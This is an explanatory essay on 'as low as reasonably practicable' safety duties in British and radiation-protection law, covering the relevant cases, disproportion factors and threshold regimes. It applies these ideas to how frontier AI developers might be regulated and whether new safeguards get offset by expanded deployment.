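# Duties to reduce AI risk "as low as reasonably practicable", compared with compliance thresholds

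## What is a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable"?

A duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP, obliges whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until any further measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. More familiar safety rules set a limit, such as a maximum speed or dose, and require nothing further of anyone who stays within it. ALARP is central to British workplace safety law, and radiation protection worldwide uses a closely related principle. The words "reasonably practicable" appeared in British statutes long before a 1949 case about a coal mine gave them their accepted meaning.

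### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell on him and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and there was no sign of it on the face of the wall. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and excused the owner only if the owner proved that this had not been reasonably practicable.

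Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, sets out both sides' arguments. The widow argued that part of the road already had timber supports, and that her husband would have lived if the Board had timbered the rest. The Board answered that nobody could tell where a glassy slant lay, so guarding against one would mean propping every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. Her lawyers replied that money was irrelevant, because the excuse covered unforeseen accidents and meddling by outsiders, not a deliberate decision to save on timber. As a fallback, they argued that if the court counted the cost of propping all the mines, it must also count all the miners the props would protect. Gilles thinks this fallback argument was correct.

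The fallback exposes a weakness in the Board's argument, which multiplied the cost of propping by the number of roads but did not multiply the benefit. If propping one road costs *c* and averts an expected harm worth *r*, then propping *N* similar roads costs *Nc* and averts *Nr*, so the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same.

The trial judge nevertheless found for the Board. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision, though it did not accept that cost was irrelevant. Lord Justice Asquith drew on Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), a case in which a worker put his hand into machinery that an engineer had left unguarded for a few minutes while testing a repair. Atkin thought the time, trouble and expense of any other protection would have been disproportionate to such a brief danger. The trial judge in *Coltness* had thought a couple of trestles or planks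 would have been enough, which suggests how much room the test leaves for judgment. Asquith turned Atkin's remark into a procedure. Before the accident, the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

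The Board lost because it offered too little evidence to weigh the risk against the cost, either for its mines as a whole or for this one road, which was four hundred yards long. CASCAIDr (2017), in its summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, adds that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support the roadway.

The three judges disagreed about what to weigh. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured its whole length when they made it. Lord Justice Tucker also started with that road, but would have considered evidence that the Board had a plan for all its roads that put other areas first and had not yet reached this one. Gilles takes the disagreement and the thin evidence as signs that the lawyers and judges were new to this kind of reasoning, which seems fair. Asquith's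 formula survived, but it left open how broadly to define the risk being assessed.

### The general duties of 1974

Parliament had been writing safety duties into law one industry at a time since the late nineteenth century, and their strictness varied. A few were absolute. Some applied "so far as practicable", which courts came to read as requiring every feasible precaution, whatever its cost. More often the wording was "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP, which allowed duty-holders to take cost into account.

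The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied this last wording to every employer. Section 2 requires an employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing safe plant and systems of work, handling substances safely, and training and supervising employees. Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people it doesn't employ to risks to their health or safety. This duty covers even people who have no contract with the employer and have never heard of it.

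Sections 2 and 3 are much broader than the 1911 mining Act, which named roofs and sides, because they cover whatever risks the business creates. The duty also applies before anyone is injured. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at British nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) that the possibility of harm is enough, provided it is reasonably foreseeable.

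The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the older cases still guide how the phrase is read, but that the Act's general duties create no rights in civil proceedings. Edwards's widow therefore could not have brought her case under them. Public regulators enforce these duties instead, with ONR covering nuclear sites and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and local authorities covering most other workplaces.

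ONR summarises the test as two questions for the duty holder, the person or company that has the safety duty: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do that? The presumption is that it should act. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (2024) gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Between these extremes, the duty differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The ordinary rule is to adopt a measure when its safety benefit, *B*, exceeds its cost, *C*. The ALARP rule is to adopt it unless *C* exceeds *kB*, where *k* is a number greater than one that the law has never fixed. A company may therefore have to pay for a measure that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. It also cannot use a lack of money as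 a reason not to act, since ONR holds every duty holder to the same standard whatever its size or resources.

Gilles doubts that the extra weight changes much in negligence suits, because English judges weigh the two sides by impression and seldom put figures on either. That may well be true of a judge looking back at a single accident, but it is less persuasive for a regulator discussing a proposed design with its owner, where the presumption determines who has to produce the argument.

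Most duty holders follow relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient, and never do the calculation themselves. They depart from good practice only if they can show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. Where a technology is too new for good practice to be established, HSE expects them to follow whatever relevant practice exists and then work from first principles, weighing each further measure against the risk it would remove.

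HSE lists as a fallacy the belief that ALARP means continually raising standards. Duty holders should review new controls as they appear, but must adopt one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to what it achieves. The obligation to consider whether to do more is permanent, though sometimes nothing more will be worth doing. An older plant may lawfully fall short of modern standards. A company that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice may drop back to it, and HSE will accept looser controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought.

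### ALARP, SFAIRP and ALARA

SFAIRP and ALARP mean almost the same thing. SFAIRP is the statutory wording and describes how much a duty holder must do to reduce risk, while ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once the duty holder has done it. HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, also treats them as interchangeable for practical purposes.

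ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the corresponding principle in radiation protection, and it applies to doses rather than to risk in general. A British nuclear operator must both reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable and reduce radiation doses to as low as reasonably achievable. The UK government says that neither means minimising risk or dose at any cost.

The important difference between ALARP and ALARA is that the ALARP test counts only the risk and the sacrifice that belong to the duty holder's own business. When the Environment Agency applies ALARA to public exposure from radioactive waste, it takes economic and social factors into account, so the judgment can include considerations beyond the operator's own finances. "Reduction duty" is a convenient name for ALARP, ALARA and similar duties.

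British regulators pair the reduction duty with the tolerability of risk framework, which sorts risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are too high for society to live with in ordinary circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are on the scale of crossing a road or taking a routine flight. Between them are risks that people will tolerate for the sake of some benefit, so long as the duty holder keeps them ALARP. According to ONR, the duty applies at every level of risk, not only in the middle region. ONR marks the boundaries between regions with numerical targets, and the regulator uses the regions mainly to decide where to focus its attention. A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable, or be broadly acceptable before the duty holder has done everything the law requires, although ONR will not usually press for more in the second case. HSE has been reviewing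 its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### The other way to regulate

Under threshold compliance, an activity is lawful or is approved once its risk, dose or capability is below a fixed limit, and the law requires nothing more. British nuclear law also contains rules like this, such as individual dose limits and permitted discharges, and the UK government tells operators to be clear about which of their obligations set goals and which set limits.

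Radiation protection combines the two regimes. In the United States, dose limits cap the radiation that workers and the public may receive, while ALARA has kept exposures as low as practical beneath those limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to keep the limits and drop ALARA.

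Suppose the legal limit on radiation exposure is 20 units a year, a plant's workers receive 8, and a new shield would cut that to 5 at modest cost. If the limit is the only rule, the plant already complies and doesn't have to install the shield. Under a reduction duty, the plant must install it even though exposure is already well below the limit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the 3 units saved.

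The limit has the advantage that everyone can tell when the plant has met it. British nuclear companies told the government that under ALARP they struggle to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that this doubt can cause delay and needless caution. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a similar complaint about the American rule, ALARA, from Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. She calls ALARA a fair idea that in practice pushed companies into ever stricter protection and left the meaning of "reasonable" unclear.

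The same choice arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rules for them, including the ones they write for themselves, rely heavily on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. It is looser than a dose limit because it marks the point at which the danger calls for different treatment, rather than capping the exposure itself.

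Developers may support a decision to release a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice is well established in the nuclear industry, where the duty holder both writes and owns the safety case, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). A safety case can be used under either regime, but its main claim differs. Under a threshold, the developer argues that its model falls below the threshold or that the required safeguards are in place. Under a reduction duty, it must also argue that no further measure is reasonably practicable, as ONR expects a nuclear safety case to show.

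Suppose a developer builds a much better filter for blocking dangerous requests, so its risk falls further below whatever limit applies. Under threshold compliance, the company may use this extra headroom to release a more powerful model or relax another control, which can offset some or all of the filter's benefit. A reduction duty appears to forbid this, because the company would have to justify each control it left out, however far its risk was below the limit. But ONR allows a duty holder to count lost profit as part of the sacrifice, and a frontier developer could argue that holding back a stronger model would cost it a great deal of profit. It is therefore unclear which regime would ensure that a new safeguard lowers the risk.

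## Does such a duty stop a new safeguard from being offset by riskier activity?

A reduction duty makes it hard for a company to respond to a new safeguard by dropping an old one, but it does much less to stop the company from expanding the risky activity. In a simple model, total risk is *R* = *a* × *h*, where *a* is the scale or capability of what the company deploys (such as the number of reactors it runs, or the reach and power of its AI models) and *h* is the risk from each unit. Suppose the legal limit on *R* is 10 and the company operates at *a* = 10 and *h* = 1, so it is at the limit and cannot grow.

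### Headroom and offsetting

The company now installs a safeguard that halves *h*, the risk per unit of activity. If it changes nothing else, its risk falls to 5, which is 5 below the limit. Under threshold compliance, it may then double its activity to 20, which brings the risk back to 10. The same is true of any limit *L*, because the company may carry on activity up to *L*/*h*, and halving *h* doubles that amount. Under a reduction duty, its risk stays at 5 as long as its activity stays at 10.

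However, activity may increase. If it grows from 10 to 16, the risk rises from 5 to 8, offsetting three of the five units of risk that the safeguard removed.

| After halving *h*, the company | Activity | Total risk | Share of the safeguard's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its activity the same | 10 | 5 | none |
| expands moderately | 16 | 8 | 60% |
| expands to the limit | 20 | 10 | 100% |
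| expands past the limit | 24 | 12 | 140% |

A threshold permits everything in the table except the expansion to 24. A reduction duty with no limit attached is weaker in this respect, because it does not cap the total and so might permit that expansion too.

The threshold encourages offsetting only if it was limiting the company's activity before the safeguard. Suppose customers want just 6 units of activity. The safeguard cuts the company's risk from 6 to 3, but the company has no new reason to expand because it was already below the limit. If customers want 14 units, the company will expand from 10 to 14 once the safeguard allows it, and its risk will be 7. The amount of offsetting therefore depends on how much growth the limit was preventing. This also bears on whether American radiation doses would rise towards the limits without ALARA.

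One advantage of a binding threshold is that it gives the company a commercial reason to invent safeguards, because each one lets it expand its activity without exceeding the threshold. Under a reduction duty with activity held fixed, a safeguard is mostly an expense.

Overrating a safeguard also does more harm under a threshold. Suppose the company believes its safeguard has cut *h* to 0.5 when the true figure is 0.8. If it expands to 20, its actual risk is 16, well above where it started. If it had stayed at 10, the risk would have been 8, so the safeguard would still have done some good. The danger is considerable for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes risk estimates as still highly unreliable and warns that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. One remedy is to stop companies from using all the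 room below the limit. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, asks companies to show that the margin between their assessed risk and the limit significantly exceeds any uncertainty in the assessment. With an uncertainty of 3 units, the company in the model would have to keep its assessed risk somewhere below 7, which means fewer than 14 units of activity.

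### What the duty weighs

The ALARP test applies to safety measures, so it covers a company's decision to expand only if someone treats not expanding as a measure the company could take, which regulators seldom do.

For example, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn note on Britain's major accident regulations, tells chemical plant operators to start by listing everything else they could do to reduce the risk. HSE comments that in only a minority of cases will there be nothing left to do short of shutting the plant completely, so closure is evidently not normally on the list.

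Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, applies a similar duty, and its *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) gives a fuller example. An imaginary freight company worries that badly balanced loads could derail its trains. It first considers giving up loading and carrying freight, which would eliminate the risk, but rejects the idea because freight is its core business, without comparing the lost income with the lives at stake. It then compares new scales with an automated loading system and chooses the automated system, which costs more but is safer and more efficient. A more efficient terminal could well handle more freight, but ONRSR does not consider that possibility.

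HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says that for an existing plant, the comparison of risk and sacrifice should start from the current situation. If the company in the model has already grown to 16, an inspector starts from a risk of 8 and looks for ways to get *h* below 0.5, without asking whether the company should have stayed at 10.

The duty does take some account of scale. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard over reducing it, and reducing it over only controlling it. One of its examples of reduction is keeping a smaller stock of a dangerous chemical. But ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the goal as the minimum stock needed for the facility's required function. A plant that needs 20 tonnes of chlorine to meet its production target should not keep 100, but the owner decides whether that production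 target is too high.

Building more copies of the same plant gets even less scrutiny. When a company builds a series of reactors to one design, ONR will generally accept the last one built as the template for the next, without reopening settled ALARP arguments, provided the overall risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the company makes a suitable case. The company must still learn from experience and allow for differences between sites. This policy makes sense for reactor construction, where constant redesign brings its own risks and delays. It also means that building a second identical reactor can roughly double *a* without anyone having to show that having two reactors is better than having one.

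### When the duty does limit growth

Growth in activity can make the duty require further safeguards, because each safeguard then removes more risk. If each unit of risk is valued at £1 million a year and the disproportion factor is 3 (the right figure is disputed), the company must spend up to £3 million a year per unit removed. At an activity of 10, a measure that costs £4 million a year and cuts *h* by 0.1 removes 1 unit, so the company need not adopt it. At an activity of 16, the same measure removes 1.6 units, which justifies spending up to £4.8 million a year, so the company must adopt it. Its risk then falls from 8 to 6.4.

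This works only if the cost of the measure does not rise with the scale of the activity. The pit props in *Edwards* do not meet this condition, because their cost rises in step with the number of roads. Software may often meet it, because a developer can build a filter once and apply it to every user, although the cost of running the filter still grows with use. For AI developers, the duty could therefore recover part of the safety benefit lost to expansion, provided that someone repeats the assessment as the business grows. Nuclear operators often have to do this. ONR expects them to update the safety case whenever they modify the plant or change how they operate it.

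A regulator could go further and weigh the expansion itself, treating restraint as a measure and the forgone profit as its cost. With the same figures, one more unit of activity adds *h* units of risk, so the company may expand only if that unit would earn more than £3 million × *h*. This minimum is £3 million before the safeguard and £1.5 million afterwards. A company that could earn £2 million from each extra unit would therefore be free to expand only after installing the safeguard. Testing the expansion blocks growth that isn't worth its risk, but it does not guarantee that total risk falls, and the safeguard makes the test easier to pass.

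It is unsettled whether a company may count profits of this kind. ONR's example of lost profit is a power station outage, and if the work only lengthens an outage that would have happened anyway, the operator may count only the extension. A draft checklist from UKOPA (2004), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, is similarly narrow, allowing a company to count business losses from a shutdown whose sole purpose is to install the measure. ONRSR is looser and accepts any effect on productivity. All three were concerned with existing operations, and counting income that a company hopes to earn from future growth would extend their approach considerably. If regulators allowed this, the most profitable activities would be the hardest to restrain.

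Losses to the public, by contrast, do not count. UKOPA excludes costs that fall on anyone but the duty holder, and ONR considers it has no authority to judge national needs such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". A developer could perhaps cite its own lost revenue as a reason not to limit deployment, but under these rules it could not cite the loss to hospitals or schools that wanted to use the model.

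A ceiling guards against offsetting more dependably than a reduction duty does. If the company in the model is subject to both a limit of 10 and a reduction duty, it cannot expand to 24, though it may still expand to 16. British radiation law combines a limit with a reduction duty in this way. For risk more generally, ONR has Basic Safety Levels, numerical levels above which it regards a risk as unacceptable. ONR may still let an existing plant run above one if the owner shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise it will consider closing the plant or curtailing its activity, which directly restricts *a*. Koessler and colleagues class ALARP and risk thresholds as different kinds of acceptance criterion, and do not argue that AI companies should rely on thresholds alone.

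Whether a ceiling on risk prevents this offsetting depends largely on what the ceiling covers. ONR's draft sets the Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 people or more at 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. Ten sites at exactly that level would each meet it, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. Similarly, if the ceiling applied to each AI model, a developer that could release ten models could create up to about ten times the risk allowed for one.

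A company might also try to average its risk over time. A plant that runs at a risk of 5 for eleven months and 50 for one month has an average of 8.75, which is within a limit of 10. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on such averaging, or solely on the dangerous period being short.

### Reverse ALARP

A company can also use up headroom by letting *h* rise again. Reverse ALARP is the argument that a company may remove an existing safeguard, or leave a broken one unrepaired, because the saving now exceeds the benefit. The crudest version leaves out the disproportion factor. If a control costs £2 million a year to run and prevents £1 million of expected harm, the saving from removing it would exceed the benefit. But with a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to £3 million to prevent that harm, so it must keep the control.

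Oil & Gas UK describes a version that is harder to answer. A safety system fails on an installation near the end of its life, and the owner argues that repairing it would cost grossly more than the repair is worth. Suppose the system cost £4 million when the installation had twenty years of operation ahead, and prevents £200,000 of expected harm a year. Its lifetime benefit, ignoring discounting, was also £4 million, so the owner had to install it. If it breaks with one year left and the repair costs £2 million, the cost is ten times the benefit. Oil & Gas UK rejects the owner's argument even though the arithmetic is correct.

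HSE objects that this arithmetic cannot override good practice. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis state that such an analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision and cannot undermine existing standards and good practice. Its instructions to inspectors of hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, add that the duty rules out a significantly cheaper option that protects people less, and that relaxing a control "will be exceptional". Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. In both cases the danger has shrunk, which is not so when a company merely finds a control expensive.

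HSE has since withdrawn those instructions. *ALARP*, a set of slides by Bampton, the head of the British Occupational Hygiene Society, repeats the rule about exceptional relaxation but also reports that a rework of ALARP is under way. The nuclear regulator, ONR, has a clearer position. It states in its current guide that it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. It will accept a facility's short remaining life as a reason not to *add* an improvement, typically where the closure date is irrevocably fixed and no more than ten years away.

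Oil & Gas UK's reasoning goes further than HSE's and is less convincing. Oil & Gas UK argues that because the company installed the measure, reinstalling or repairing it must be good practice. That does not follow if the company had voluntarily done more than good practice required, and HSE allows such a company to return to that standard. Making every voluntary safeguard permanent would also discourage companies from trying new ones. Oil & Gas UK does allow an exception where the original reason for the measure no longer applies, for instance because the hazard is gone.

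One exception on ONRSR's longer list matters a great deal for offsetting. A company may be able to remove a control if other or new controls have reduced the amount of risk that it prevents. In the model with activity at 10, suppose an older control was already halving the risk per unit, so *h* would have been 2 without it. Before the new safeguard, the old control reduced total risk from 20 to 10. With the new safeguard in place, the old control reduces total risk only from 10 to 5. If the old control costs £20 million a year, the ratio of its cost to its benefit has risen from 2 to 4, which is above the factor of 3. The company may then argue that it can remove the old control. If it removes it, total risk goes back to 10, the level before the new safeguard.

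In its withdrawn instructions, HSE addressed this by asking companies to compare every option, and every combination of options, with the same baseline, and to adopt all those that were reasonably practicable. If the new safeguard costs £10 million a year, the two controls together cost £30 million and reduce the risk from 20 to 5, a benefit of £15 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is 2, so the company must keep both. The same controls thus pass or fail depending on whether the company assesses them together or one at a time, and a company that wants to drop one will prefer to assess them one at a time.

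ONRSR, the Australian regulator, does not let a company move resources from people at lower risk to people at higher risk if that leaves the first group with less protection than is reasonably practicable. This prevents a company from funding a safeguard in one place by neglecting another. However, moving a fixed budget to where the danger is greatest could save more lives overall. The regulator responds that the budget isn't fixed, because a company that cannot afford a reasonably practicable control should not be carrying on the activity.

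### Justification

Radiation protection has a separate principle, called justification, for deciding whether an activity should take place at all. It is one of the three main principles of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations form the basis of most national rules. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. The other two principles, optimisation (the ALARA principle) and dose limits, then apply to the activities that pass this test. An activity that fails it should not go ahead, even if its operator could reduce the doses cheaply and thoroughly. European law, for example, bans the deliberate addition of radioactive material to toys, cosmetics and jewellery, even in very small amounts.

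Justification counts the benefits to society that the ALARP test leaves out. In Britain, ministers generally decide whether nuclear power is justified, and in 2010 the energy secretary ruled that two new reactor designs were. The safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has no such role. ONR's draft has eight fundamental principles, drawn from those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. ONR's eight include optimisation and a limit on individual risk, but no justification test. ONR explains that the agency's principles have a wider scope than its own.

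Justification may not prevent offsetting. British ministers decide on a class or type of practice, so a favourable decision on a reactor design covers the tenth reactor as well as the first. In medicine, by contrast, a practitioner must justify each patient's exposure individually. Suppose a new scanner halves the dose per scan and doctors then scan twice as many people. The total dose is unchanged, so in the terms of the model the extra scans have fully offset the safeguard. If each extra scan did its patient more good than harm, the offsetting is little cause for concern. But if doctors ordered the scans only because the machine was available, they exposed patients to risk without benefit, which a check on each scan should have prevented.

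For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents to the individual scan are the decisions that Koessler and colleagues say carry most of the risk, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. A justification test at those points would depend on whether a more powerful model was worth its added risk to the public. A reduction duty in its usual form would cover only how safely the company could carry out its decision to build the model, not the decision itself.

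## How much must be spent before cost is "grossly disproportionate"?

Regulators and companies use disproportion factors from 1 to 10, and the choice of factor largely decides how much a company must spend on safety. Judges disagree about whether the cost has to be *grossly* disproportionate, and the UK government has promised to clarify the law for the nuclear industry.

### The calculation

A company must adopt a safety measure unless

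*C* ÷ (*n* × *v*) > *k*

where *C* and *k* are again the cost and the disproportion factor, *n* is the expected number of deaths the measure prevents, and *v* is the value of preventing one death.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people, and its owner plans to run it for another fifty years. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.001 × 50, or 5. New storage tanks would remove the danger and cost £30 million. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the tanks' benefit is £10 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.

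| Disproportion factor | Most the owner must spend | Must the owner buy the tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 million | no |
| 2 | £20 million | no |
| 3 | £30 million | yes, just |
| 10 | £100 million | yes |

The £2 million comes mainly from research into what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor who wrote about the meaning of "reasonably practicable" after two important court decisions in 2011, gave the Department for Transport's figure at that time as £1.5 million.

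The official value has since risen. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a study of British nuclear regulation for the government, calculates that a railway project spent more than £300,000 on each bat it protected, a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. That implies a Treasury value of roughly £1.8 million to £2 million.

Deciding what belongs in *C* can matter as much as choosing *k*. HSE lets a company count the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it, but not the cost of extras that the measure doesn't need. The company must also subtract any savings. If the new tanks would save £12 million in repairs, their net cost is £18 million and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.8, so the owner would have to buy them even at a factor of 2.

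Delay, by contrast, raises the ratio. If installing the tanks closed the plant for long enough to lose £42 million of income, and the owner could count all of it, the net cost would be £60 million and the ratio would be 6. Fingleton wants regulators to recognise the impact of significant delays in such calculations. For a large reactor, where a few months' delay can cost more than the equipment that caused it, this could change many decisions even if the disproportion factor stayed the same.

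### Where the factors come from

The best-known figures come from HSE's evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For members of the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE still treats these figures as a starting point and has never published a formula for choosing between them.

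According to Fingleton, people in the nuclear industry have come to use a disproportion factor of 10 for an installation at the Basic Safety Level (BSL), the upper edge of the tolerable region, and 1 for an installation at the Basic Safety Objective (BSO), the lower edge. ONR's policy is less exact. ONR expects the disproportion to be very high where a plant fails to meet a BSL, and considers it very likely that the owner could reasonably do more.

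Under the sliding scale, owners must spend more on the largest risks both because the factor is higher and because the same proportional reduction removes more risk. Suppose the BSL is 100 units of risk and the BSO is 1 unit. A measure that halves the risk removes 50 units at the BSL and half a unit at the BSO, so it is worth a hundred times as much at the BSL. After each benefit is multiplied by its factor, the owner at the BSL must be willing to pay a thousand times as much for the measure.

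The range that Fingleton describes also doesn't settle how the factor rises between its two end points. If it rises in a straight line from 1 to 10, a plant with a risk of 10 units has a factor of about 1.8. If it instead rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in risk, the same plant has a factor of 5.5. The owner could refuse a measure with a ratio of 3, like the storage tanks, under the first method but would have to adopt it under the second.

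A factor of 1 is the ordinary cost-benefit rule, so at the BSO the industry already doesn't apply a "gross disproportion" test in practice. The argument over whether the law requires that test matters mainly for larger risks.

### What the courts have said

"Gross disproportion" comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*, the 1949 mining case. Elliott and Appleby point out that the court had too little evidence to apply the test, so it decided the case without it. *Edwards* was also a claim for compensation, while breaching the duties in the 1974 Act carries criminal penalties.

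*Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), decided by the House of Lords, had facts much like those of *Edwards*. A mine roof fell because of a slickenside, a smooth slip surface hidden in the rock. Regulations required the company to make its roofs secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". The company tested them by tapping but did not prop them. It won, unlike the mine operator in *Edwards*.

None of the five judges in *Marshall* used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Three preferred *Coltness*, the 1938 case about the unguarded machine, and Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Reid thought an employer must take any practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. But he added that courts should not lightly find a precaution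 unreasonable when men's lives may be at stake. His approach also favours safety over cost, but he did not say by how much.

The most direct criticism of the phrase "grossly disproportionate" came in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), which concerned factory workers with hearing damage from noise. The employers won by a majority that included Lord Mance, who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In his view, the statute requires an employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The two dissenting judges referred to the test without making this objection.

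Lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark binds other courts. *Baker* was about the Factories Act 1961, whose wording is close to that of the 1974 Act. *Back to the future?* (Cetnik and Keen, 2011) suggested that the decision might affect how courts interpret statutes well beyond deafness claims. Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal treated *Baker* as relevant to two criminal appeals under the 1974 Act, though mainly on whether an employer could have foreseen the danger. The court did not say how far cost must outweigh benefit. It said that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances, including the likelihood and gravity of an injury and the implications of the methods for avoiding it.

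Regulators are more confident in the "gross" disproportion test than the legal authority for it justifies. But Lord Mance's objection does not establish a factor of 1, under which employers could stop spending where cost equals benefit. The 1974 Act contains neither the word "grossly" nor a rule setting that limit, and a court could read "reasonably" as requiring employers to spend somewhat more than the benefit without using Asquith's phrase.

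Parliament has had several chances to resolve this. In 2006 a House of Lords committee complained that ill-defined concepts in risk regulation could encourage excessive caution. In 2008 a House of Commons committee recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, review the term "reasonably practicable", but the government refused.

### Should the scales be weighted?

One reason to require more than £1 of spending for each £1 of benefit is that the estimates may be wrong. Suppose the chemical plant's owner has underestimated the chance of an explosion, and the true figure is 3 in 1,000 a year. The tanks would then prevent fifteen expected deaths, worth £30 million, which is what they cost. At a factor of 1, the owner's mistaken estimate would have justified refusing them. The duty holder usually prepares these estimates, knows the plant better than the regulator, and saves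 money if the danger looks small. A higher factor leaves a margin for such errors.

Fairness is another reason to require the plant's owner to spend more on reducing risk than the benefit is worth. Workers and neighbours bear most of the danger, while the owner takes the profit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Requiring the owner to spend more gives some extra protection to people who did not choose the risk.

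However, a high factor can waste money that would save more lives elsewhere. The tanks cost £30 million and prevent five deaths, which is £6 million per death. If a road safety programme could prevent a death for £1 million, the same money would prevent thirty. This objection is strong when a public body is spending a fixed budget. It is weaker for a private company, which would probably not give the money it saved on tanks to a road safety programme. Nuclear power falls between the two, since Fingleton finds that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and that consumers and taxpayers bear its excess costs.

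Elliott and Appleby use the National Health Service to argue that safety law cannot sensibly require a public body to spend money that Parliament has not given it. The body that assesses NHS treatments compares their cost with the extra years of healthy life they bring, and is supposed to set its cost limit so that total spending stays within the budget. However, the duty to reduce risk makes no allowance for a lack of money, because otherwise a small firm's employees could lawfully face more danger than a large firm's. Hospital staff might also lawfully face more danger if hospitals could use their budgets to justify spending less on safety.

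Regulators can also count caution twice. If the owner of the chemical plant has assumed the worst about every valve and the wind, the estimate of five deaths may already be far too high, and multiplying the resulting benefit by 10 would add a second margin. The factor works best with central estimates, so a regulator needs to know which kind of estimate it has before deciding how large a factor to apply.

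Elliott and Appleby go further and would set the factor for criminal cases *below* 1. They argue that a crime must involve a worse lapse than liability for compensation requires. They suggest limits of £1.5 million per death prevented for civil liability and about £0.5 million for criminal guilt. If the same ratio is applied to today's figures, the owner of the chemical plant would commit a crime only by refusing a measure that would prevent all five deaths for less than about £3.3 million.

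Their argument depends on the prosecution having to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the measure was worth its cost. But they acknowledge that once the prosecution has shown exposure to a risk, the employer has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. That undermines the case for such a low figure. It also seems wrong to let uncertainty about the evidence change what the employer should have done. A court can acquit an employer when the case is doubtful without telling every employer that it may leave out measures worth three times their cost.

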